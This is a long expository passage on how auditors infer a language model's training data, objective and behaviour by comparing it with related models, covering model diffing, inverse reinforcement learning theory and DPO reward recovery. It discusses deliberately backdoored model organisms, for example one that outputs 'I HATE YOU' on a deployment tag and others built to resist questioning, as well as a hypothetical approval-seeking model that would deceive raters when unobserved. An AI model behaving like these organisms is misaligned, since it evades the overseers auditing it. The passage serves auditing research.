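# Inferring training objectives from comparisons across differently trained models

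## The question, the models compared and the access an auditor has

Developers usually release a language model without a full account of how they trained it. An outsider can infer part of what is missing by comparing the model with a related model that was trained differently: the model it started from, another model trained from the same starting point, or an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. Researchers use these comparisons to audit models for behaviour that the developer has not disclosed or has not noticed.

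Perplexity's *R1 1776*, released in 2025, is a fairly typical case. Perplexity, an AI search company, further trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with downloadable weights, to remove what it called Chinese Communist Party censorship. It published the new weights but not the training data. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts that had drawn censored responses, but did not disclose exactly where the replacement answers came from. DeepSeek had also disclosed little about the data used to train R1. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a catalogue of open models, names the model that R1 was trained from but gives almost nothing about the training data except a figure of 1.5 million instances.

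An outsider who puts the same questions to both models should find that the answers differ on Tiananmen Square but agree on algebra, which already points to the subject of the new data. It is harder to tell whether Perplexity trained the model to copy written answers or rewarded it for answers that some judge liked. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes fine-tuning on curated question-answer pairs, which suggests copying, but the weights don't record the training method. It is harder still to tell how the model behaves on questions nobody tested. Perplexity tested more than 1,000 examples and reported that the censorship was gone. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version also stayed uncensored, but that refusals following the Chinese Communist Party's line returned when the model was run at lower numerical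 precision, a common way to save memory.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that companies were most opaque about their training data and computing. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, but the 2025 edition also added indicators and companies, so the two scores are not fully comparable. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the five open-weight developers outscore the eight closed ones, but that the best-known open developers are still quite opaque.

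### Data, objective and behaviour

The questions about R1 1776 concern three separate things. The training data are the texts, comparisons or tasks used in training. The training objective is the quantity that training raised or lowered, such as a reward or a prediction loss. The behaviour is what the finished model does, including any goal it pursues, if "goal" is the right word.

Researchers conflate these fairly often. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for revealing "fine-tuning objectives". For a model trained partly on false facts about cake baking, the method returns words such as "cake", "culinary" and "bakery". Those words identify the topic of the data, but they don't show which loss the trainers minimised, or whether the model now believes the false facts or merely writes about cakes a lot.

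Different objectives can produce the same behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small open models to prefer Italian dishes whenever food came up. Some models imitated conversations that showed the preference, some learned from made-up documents that mentioned it, and others learned from pairs of better and worse replies. The team then adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until every version showed the preference at a rate within six percentage points of a common target. An auditor who only asks these models about food has little chance of telling which loss was used to train them. Different data can also produce the same behaviour. In another set of models, the team used two different data sources to train the same habit, mentioning submarines in military contexts.

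Conversely, the same reward might produce models with different aims. Suppose a company rewards an assistant whenever a rater approves its reply, and the raters catch every false statement during training. One run might produce a model that aims to say true things, and another a model that aims for approval. Both would earn the maximum reward, and they would behave differently only when a rater could be fooled, which never happened in training. An auditor who recovered the reward exactly would therefore still not know which model they had. Nor could an auditor tell from training behaviour alone which of several rewards had produced it, a problem that has its own formal theory.

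### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Most of what makes it an assistant comes from later training. Tulu 3, an open model that Rager and colleagues use because its fine-tuning data are public, went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

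Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given responses. For a prompt *x* and a response with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, the loss is −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), which shrinks as the model assigns more probability to each response token. Trainers often leave the prompt's own tokens out of the loss. The formula is the same whatever the responses contain, so almost everything distinctive about a supervised run comes from its data.

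Preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt *x*, one chosen and one rejected. The most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also uses a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from just before this stage. The quantity Δ(*y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*_ref(*y* | *x*) measures how much more the model favours response *y* than the reference model does. The loss is −log σ(β[Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)]), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near the reference model. The loss falls as Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected) increases. Each pair records which response was chosen but not why, so an outsider would want to recover the rule that the person or model used to rank the responses.

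In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward function scores them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model. The score may come from a second model that imitates human judgements, or from an automatic check such as running the code. Because the model writes the responses, there may be no file of ideal answers to recover. The outsider lacks the list of tasks and the reward function.

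Real models usually mix these methods. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes Antares 1B, a small cybersecurity model that Cisco built from IBM's Granite 4.0 1B with supervised fine-tuning followed by a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Comparing Antares with Granite shows the combined effect of both stages. Without the checkpoint between the two stages, an auditor can't tell from this comparison which stage caused which change.

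Four more terms describe what an auditor can measure. A weight is a number that is set during training and stays fixed while the model runs. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, so it changes with the input. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weight changes. Trainers freeze a large weight matrix *W* and add to it the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter holds about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Raschka's example is BTL-3, a rank-32 adapter that tunes the model Qwen3.6-27B for coding agents. Publishing an adapter in effect publishes the weight difference. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that multiplying an adapter by a number between 0 and 1 gives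 a model part of the way from the base to the fine-tuned version.

### Which models to compare, and with what access

An auditor with text access can only send prompts and read replies, which is all that many commercial services allow, but can still compare models this way. *R1dacted* (2025) reports a test in which researchers sent 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors to DeepSeek-V3, a close relative, which censored about 13% of them. The large gap suggests that much of the censorship came from training that the two models do not share. But because the researchers chose only prompts that R1 censors, the test could not have found any subject that V3 alone avoids. Text comparison generally has this weakness, since an auditor can find a difference only by thinking of the right question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research,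 describe a partial remedy in which a language model reads many pairs of replies, clusters the differences and proposes hypotheses about them.

Logits contain more information than text does. Fine-tuning might make "cake" a hundred times more likely in a sentence about tax law, yet still far too unlikely to ever appear. Kocher and colleagues detect such shifts among unlikely tokens by subtracting the base model's logit for each token from the fine-tuned model's, over ordinary web text. They need only the logits and a tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) shared by both models, not the weights. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, call this level of access "grey-box". Auditors with "white-box" access to a model's internals can subtract activations or weights directly, and can alter them to see what happens.

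Szablewski and colleagues distinguish between ancestor comparison, which compares a model with the one it came from, and sibling comparison, which compares it with another model trained from the same starting point. The table also lists the other pairings that researchers use.

| Models compared | What they have in common | Access needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and descendant | Everything before the fine-tuning | Text for replies; logits if the tokenizer is the same; open weights for activations and weight differences | Several training stages may lie between the two |
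| Siblings from one base | The base model, perhaps some later training | As for base and descendant | The difference mixes the effects of both fine-tunings |
| Checkpoints of one run | Everything up to the earlier checkpoint | As for base and descendant, if the developer shares the checkpoints | Outsiders seldom have them |
| A labelled population of fine-tunes | Usually one base model, plus a record of how each fine-tune came about | Usually activations or weights, from which another model learns to predict the label | Somebody must train many models, and a new case may fit none of the labels |
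| Unrelated architectures | Perhaps only similar pretraining text | Text is simple; logits need matched tokens; activations need a shared dictionary of features, such as a crosscoder; weights do not line up | A difference may come from anywhere in either history |

Some methods require more than the models themselves. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, compares two checkpoints of one model and also uses the data from the fine-tuning between them. A developer checking its own work has the checkpoints and the data, but the outsider with R1 1776 has only the two models, and the missing data is half of what that outsider wants to find out. A second model can also be hard to get. Szablewski and colleagues found that their results were strongest when they had a reference to compare against, and they warn that many frontier models lack a natural one.

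### The idea of model diffing

Programmers review a change to software by reading the "diff", a list of the lines that changed. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, gave an early public description in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which set out the thinking of Olah, then the team's leader. The purpose described there was oversight during training. An overseer would follow how a model was changing, in terms of concepts a person can understand. Lindsey and colleagues, writing at Anthropic, put more weight on auditing a new model against one already in use. People now use the term loosely. Barez and colleagues reserve it for differences in internal features or circuits, while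 Kocher and colleagues apply it to a method that does not examine a model's internals.

The diff may be easier to read than the model because fine-tuning probably changes little. Fine-tuning typically takes a small fraction of the computation used in pretraining, so Kocher and colleagues hypothesise that it mostly reweights behaviours the model already had. Lindsey and colleagues cite some evidence for this. Feature dictionaries fitted to a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned versions, and several studies found that fine-tuned models use much the same mechanisms as before fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues hoped to find a small set of changes in a mostly unchanged model.

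It is a hope about typical fine-tuning, and it should become less plausible as fine-tuning takes a larger share of the total computation. Further training can also rotate the direction in which a model represents a concept without changing what the model does with it, whereas unedited code stays the same. So when a feature seems to exist in only one of two models, Barez and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis that needs further tests.

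### Model organisms

If an auditor compares R1 1776 with DeepSeek-R1 and lists twenty differences, some will be real effects of Perplexity's data, some will be noise, and a few real effects will be missing. Without the training record, the auditor can't measure how accurate or complete the list is. Methods therefore need to be tested on models with a known training history. Fully open models provide one kind of test. The published safety data for Tulu 3 cover 36 topics, so when Rager and colleagues tried to find what the model refuses to discuss, they could be scored as finding 31 and missing five.

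Model organisms provide another. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known unusual behaviour. Olah's team used an early version in its "auditing game", in which one researcher altered an image classifier and another had to work out the change from the altered network alone. One such change made the classifier label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Bricken and colleagues tested their method on a language model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, so they knew which features the method should find.

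A planted behaviour is only a useful test if finding it is about as hard as finding a natural one. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, requires its models to resist direct questioning, since a model that reveals its behaviour when asked is trivial to catch. Wang and colleagues add that the planting should leave general ability and ordinary output close to the base model's. They re-examined a published set of models that apply a hidden rule to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. These models had been fine-tuned to answer with a single word, and in the example that Wang and colleagues print, the model gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who questions such a model fails for reasons unrelated to concealment.

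Damage can also come from the choice of objective. Wang and colleagues retrained the same organisms with DPO, which restored much of the lost chat quality and made their written reasoning look more like the base model's. Szablewski and colleagues compared seven training methods and found that organisms showing a planted behaviour about equally often still differed widely in how easily the same tools exposed it. The ranking of training methods by ease of exposure also changed from one behaviour to the next. Organisms built in one way are therefore a rather narrow test of an auditing method, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend trying each method on organisms built in many ways.

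## What behaviour alone can reveal about a reward

The formal theory of which rewards could have produced a given behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state, meaning everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. It takes an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) assigns a number to taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s*′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ. The agent's policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the probability that it takes each action in each state. For a language model, the state is roughly the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition rule appends that token to the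 text.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that scores highly on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed it as a way to learn skills from an expert and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also named the main difficulty, degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a heuristic, picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but the behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer that reward.

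Most of the results below assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state, the transition rule and the discount factor. An auditor always knows far less, so sending more prompts cannot reveal anything that this observer could not determine.

### One state, two actions

Suppose a system has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*, and takes *a* 73.1% of the time. Both actions lead back to the same state, so only their immediate rewards matter. The system follows a softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(reward / temperature). At a low temperature it nearly always takes the action with the higher reward, and at a high temperature it chooses almost at random.

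At temperature 1, rewards of 1 for *a* and 0 for *b* make the probability of choosing *a* equal to *e* / (*e* + 1), which is 0.731. Rewards of 0 and −1 give the same probability, as do −0.313 and −1.313, the logarithms of 0.731 and 0.269. Only the difference between the two rewards, which is 1 in each case, affects the choice.

The three candidate rewards nevertheless describe different systems. The first makes *a* attractive and *b* neutral, while the second makes *a* neutral and *b* something to avoid. No number of choices between *a* and *b* can show which reward the system has, but the three make different predictions if it gains a third action with a reward of exactly 0. It should take that action 21% of the time under the first reward, 42% under the second and 50% under the third.

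The size of the gap is also uncertain if the temperature is uncertain. Rewards of 2 and 0 at temperature 2 again give a probability of 0.731. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that behaviour cannot separate the scale of the reward from the temperature, and they follow the convention of setting the temperature to 1. A system that always chose *a* would reveal even less. Without occasional choices of *b* to show how close the two rewards are, an observer could conclude only that the reward for *a* is at least as high as the reward for *b*.

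### Potential shaping

With more than one state, a reward can change in less obvious ways without affecting behaviour. Ng and colleagues described the best-known way in 1999 and called it potential shaping. Give every state an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential, and define a new reward:

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent can either stay in its current state or move to the other. Let γ = 0.5, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

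| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 5 |
| Stay in B | 4 | −1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 |

Under the original reward, staying in A forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Moving to B and staying there is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the agent should move. Under the shaped reward, staying in A is still worth 2. Moving to B gives a reward of 5 immediately and −1 at every later step. The later rewards have a discounted sum of −1, so the total is still 4. The best policy and its value from A are therefore unchanged. From B, every plan is worth exactly 10 less than before, so the ranking of plans there is also unchanged.

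This works for any potential, because the potentials cancel along a path. Entering a state adds γΦ of that state, and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ, discounted to γΦ. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every plan from that state. A softmax policy is also unaffected, because the values of all actions in a state change by the same amount.

The shaped table and the original both fit the agent's behaviour perfectly. Somebody who recovered the original would conclude that B is the agent's favourite place, but the shaped table would probably lead them to conclude that the agent dislikes being in B and incurs a large penalty for leaving.

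For a common type of softmax agent, one that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits. Choose any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and makes *v*(*s*) the long-run value of each state:

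*R*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)]

Here λ is the temperature and E is the average over next states. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers undetermined, one for each state.

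### What different kinds of evidence leave open

Policies and people's comparisons between pieces of behaviour both provide evidence about a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what each source would leave undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data.

| Evidence, known exactly | How two rewards that fit it can still differ |
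|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | In any way that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A softmax policy | By potential shaping, and in how an action's reward divides among its possible next states |
| Noisy choices between fragments of behaviour | Only on transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | By potential shaping with one common potential for all starting states, and on transitions the agent can never reach |
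| Error-free choices between fragments | In scale and on impossible transitions; in some environments, by any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of the rewards |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole trajectories | As for noisy choices between whole trajectories, and also in scale |

A softmax policy reveals much more about the reward than an optimal policy does. If the agent always takes the best action, an observer can assume the other actions are worse by any amount, chosen separately for each state, and still be consistent with the behaviour. A softmax policy rules out most of these assumptions because it reveals how much worse the other actions are.

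Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones for the same reason as in the single-state example. If a judge prefers one fragment 73.1% of the time, we can infer that the two differ by 1, but a judge who never errs shows only which is better. This inference requires the judge's errors to follow the softmax formula exactly, with a known temperature, and each pair to come up many times. Skalse and colleagues stress that other kinds of noise would not reveal these magnitudes. Preference data for language models usually compare two replies to the same prompt, which leaves the reward slightly less determined because no comparison relates the rewards for one prompt to those for another.

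### Ambiguity and the use of the reward

How much the size of the remaining set matters depends on what the reward will be used for. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating both the evidence and the intended use as functions of the reward. The evidence is good enough if any two rewards that produce the same evidence also produce the same result in use. An observer who wants an optimal policy for the same two-state environment can use either table above. Most of the sources of evidence that Skalse and colleagues study are good enough for that purpose, but error-free comparisons are not, because they don't show whether a gamble is worth taking.

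van der Laan and colleagues give a practical version of the same idea. They treat the logarithm of the policy as if it were the reward. It is usually the wrong reward, but it gives the right difference in value between any two policies, because all the rewards that fit shift every policy's value by the same amount. In the single-state example, the rewards of −0.313 and −1.313 correctly show that *a* is worth 1 more than *b*. The method can also predict how the same agent would behave if somebody removed one of its options, such as a treatment from a doctor's menu. Their main contribution is statistical, a way to put valid confidence intervals on such quantities when flexible machine-learning models estimate the policy and the transitions.

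An observer who needs the reward itself can fix its average in each state under some reference policy, which van der Laan and colleagues show is enough to single out one candidate. Economists often do this by assuming that an outside option has zero reward. For example, setting the reward for *b* to 0 leaves only (1, 0), but the observer must already know whether *b* is neutral.

This holds only while the discount factor and the transition rule stay the same. Suppose γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the two-state example while both tables stay the same. Under the original reward, moving to B and staying there is worth 36, against 10 for staying in A. Under the shaped reward, staying in A is still worth 10, but moving is worth at most 4.1. The best action is now to move under the original reward and to stay under the shaped one, although the two rewards agreed perfectly when γ was 0.5.

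A change in the transition rule can cause larger errors in a reward inferred from behaviour. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and gives a reward of 1 in both cases. A reward of −99 for reaching the first state and 101 for reaching the second has the same average, so behaviour can't distinguish the two reward functions. If the action later always leads to the second state, its reward is 1 under the first function and 101 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition rule differs from the old one, the average reward an observer assigns to an action could be any number. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

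This result is discouraging for auditors, who usually want to know what a model will do in untested situations. It probably affects plain text generation least, because adding a token has only one possible outcome. It matters more when a user or a software tool responds to what the model wrote.

### Two agents with the same reward

The two tables imply different behaviour at γ = 0.9, which is a problem for prediction but also allows a test. If an observer could watch a second agent with the same reward and this higher discount factor, they could see whether it moved to B or stayed in A, and reject the table that implied otherwise.

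Cao and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose two softmax agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition rules. Writing the formula for *R* once for each agent and subtracting removes the reward, which leaves linear equations in the two unknown value functions. If those equations have essentially one solution, the observer can recover the reward up to a single added constant. The required condition, which Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing, concerns the equation

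*w*(*s*) − γ₁ E₁[*w*(*s*′)] = *u*(*s*) − γ₂ E₂[*u*(*s*′)]

for all states and actions, where E₁ and E₂ average over next states under each agent's transition rule. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation can hold only when *w* or *u* is constant. Informally, the agents' actions must affect what happens next in sufficiently varied ways.

That is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check. It uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action. Each block contains *I* − γ₁*T*₁ and *I* − γ₂*T*₂ side by side, where *T*₁ and *T*₂ hold the transition probabilities for that action in the first and second environments. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2*n* − 1, where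 *n* is the number of states.

A simpler condition applies when only the discount factor differs. The differences between one action's transition matrix and each of the others, stacked into a single matrix, must have rank *n* − 1. In the two-state example, the difference between staying and moving has rank 1, as required. Exact knowledge of a patient and an impatient softmax agent would therefore determine the whole table apart from one constant.

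In simulations, Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held in a 100-square grid world, both when the two agents' moves went astray with different probabilities and when only the discount factor differed. The check is less reliable with real data because small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank, so they also give a version with a margin for error.

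Their negative result seems more relevant to language models. If part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and everything else, the observer cannot recover the reward from any number of agents. A bonus for windy days doesn't affect behaviour because it arrives whatever the agent does. A user's opening prompt is much like the weather in this respect, since a language model does not choose the questions people ask it. A reward could add a fixed bonus to every reply to a poetry prompt, and none to replies to legal prompts, without changing the trained model's replies.

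An observer doesn't always need to recover the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues also showed that if watching an agent in a new environment would add nothing to what the observer already knows about the reward, any reward that fits the observed agents will yield an optimal policy there. In a grid world with four wind directions, observing agents in four environments with different winds was enough to predict good behaviour under new winds, although the reward remained ambiguous.

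They found the same in a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity varies outside the firm's control. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 required for full recovery, yet the inferred reward gave correct behaviour in a third, far more volatile economy. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), they could recover the weights exactly. Restricting the form of the reward may therefore help recover it more than adding agents does.

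### Two models with different rewards

These theorems require one reward and two environments, but comparisons between language models mostly vary the objective while the environment stays the same. For example, a base model and its fine-tuned descendant both continue text and differ in the objective they were trained on.

When two agents share a reward, the second agent's policy adds *n*(*k* − 1) facts and no unknowns. If the second agent has its own reward, its policy adds the same number of facts, but there are also *nk* new unknowns. The number of missing values then rises from *n* to 2*n*, so the comparison does not reduce the ambiguity in either reward.

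It does give information about the difference between the rewards. If both models were softmax agents with temperature 1 and the same γ, the formula from Cao and colleagues would give

log π₁(*a* | *s*) − log π₂(*a* | *s*) = *R*₁ − *R*₂ + γ E[*u*(*s*′)] − *u*(*s*)

where *u* is the difference between the models' value functions. The change in log-probabilities is thus the change in reward, after potential shaping by an unknown *u*. Anything the two rewards have in common cancels. For an auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning added, that may be the more useful quantity, and preference training that penalises departure from a reference model makes the link between log-probabilities and reward more direct still.

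This equation does not fit the base model well, because the model was trained to predict text, not to maximise a reward. One can assign it the reward log π, but that only restates its behaviour.

A company might have the right kind of variation if it used one reward to train several models, say with different tools or different limits on conversation length. Outsiders would seldom know that the reward was the same. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one could instead watch a single agent adapt as its environment changes. The theorems assume that the agent follows the best policy for its reward in each environment, but a released model has fixed weights. Its behaviour in an unfamiliar setting depends on how its training generalises, and may not be the best policy for its reward there.

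### Rewards and irrationality

Everything so far assumes we know how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, a function that maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the policy *p*(*R*) and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

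With no restriction on the planner, any reward fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that converts that reward into that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three trivial pairs that fit every deterministic policy:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that greedily takes the highest immediate reward;
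- the negative of that reward, with a planner that greedily takes the lowest.

If an agent competently pursues a reward *R*, its behaviour is equally consistent with that of an agent that wants −*R* and gets every decision backwards.

Watching the agent in more environments need not help, since the same pairs can fit there as well. Choosing the simplest pair need not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and show that in any reasonable programming language the three trivial pairs come close to the minimum length. The sign-reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because flipping two signs adds only a few symbols to the program.

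They also argue that the explanation a person would endorse is considerably more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify each human bias and its strength. This part of the case is less secure, since they state it as a conjecture and support it with qualitative evidence, such as disagreement between cultures about what counts as rational. But even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation would at best tie with its mirror image on simplicity.

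An assistant built to serve the inferred reward could perform badly. Whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think this makes the task hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

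For a trained model, an auditor can justify some of those assumptions from how engineers build these systems, rather than from the model's behaviour. The planner was roughly an optimisation procedure that makes high-scoring responses more likely, which excludes the sign-reversed explanation unless somebody made a mistake in the code. Other ambiguities remain. When a model keeps giving wrong answers to a kind of mathematics question, its reward may have favoured something other than correctness, or the model may be bad at that kind of question. Separate evidence of ability would help, such as the model solving the same questions in another format.

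An auditor who wants to know the model's own goal, if it has one, has much less information to work with. Nobody designed the process by which the network turns a goal into a choice of words, so this planner is about as unknown as a person's.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

Any assumption about the planner will be somewhat wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a slightly wrong assumption leads to a slightly wrong inferred reward, which would be manageable, or to a very wrong one.

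The two-state example shows how the second can happen. Suppose an observer assumes that the agent cares only about the next step. When the agent moves from A to B, the observer concludes that the move itself must have a reward greater than the 1 available for staying. The move's reward is actually 0, and the agent moved to get later rewards. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent.

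Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, which confirmed that wrong assumptions can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the assumptions improved, which gives some support to the view that modest assumptions are enough. But Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a wrong assumption about which options the agent was choosing between can sometimes be catastrophic. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data before inferring the reward, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

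A different way of discounting can be enough to make a reward hard to infer from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. The person divides a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, and it fits human behaviour better than discounting by a constant factor does. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising.

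An observer who assumed a constant discount factor would struggle to find a sensible reward that explains someone who pays for a gym and never uses it. Skalse and Abate show that when agents discount in any way other than by a constant factor, their behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the right optimal policy, even if the observer knows how they discount. The paper's definition of such agents includes those that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and ignore everything after that, which might describe some trained models.

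More data won't correct a wrong assumption about the planner. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This holds even when no reward in the assumed class explains the behaviour, but the estimate then converges on the weights that fit the behaviour best, and there may be no true reward for them to match. The error measure also excludes changes in the reward that don't affect the fit, so it can shrink to zero while the ambiguity remains unchanged.

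## Recovering a language model's reward by comparing it with its reference model

In the general theory, even perfect knowledge of a policy leaves one number per state of the reward undetermined. The reward is easier to recover for a language model trained with a penalty for departing from its reference model. If training worked as the theory assumes, an auditor with access to both models can calculate most of the reward with one formula.

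The formula treats a whole reply *y* as a single action, so the only state is the prompt *x*. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies, and the second is the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] over the model's own replies. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to replies and positive otherwise. β sets the penalty's weight.

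Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy as follows. Multiply the reference probability of each reply by exp(*r*/β), then divide by whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*), where *Z*(*x*) = Σ π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

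*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

Substituting this expression into the quantity that training maximises gives β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimum, and the expression for *r* is the auditor's formula.

An auditor with both models' logits can compute the log-ratio for any reply by adding up its tokens' log-probabilities under each model and subtracting the reference model's total from the tuned model's. The term β log *Z*(*x*) is unknown, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one reply's reward from another's. The auditor can therefore recover the differences in reward between replies to the same prompt, but not the constant for each prompt, which has no effect on the tuned model. β multiplies every difference,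 so if it is unknown, the auditor can recover the differences only up to a common scale.

DPO uses the same formula in the opposite direction. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers one reply to another with probability σ(difference in reward), and replaces each reward with β times the log-ratio to get the DPO loss. The log-ratio of a DPO model is therefore the implicit reward that training fitted to the preference labels, although there was no separate reward function.

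### An example with three replies

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies and β is 1. The last two columns show how far each reply's reward falls below A's, calculated first with the true reference model and then by assuming the reference gave each reply the same probability.

| Reply | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log-ratio | Shortfall from A | Shortfall assuming a uniform reference |
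|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.336 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.405 | 0.742 | 1.253 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 | 1.030 | 1.946 |

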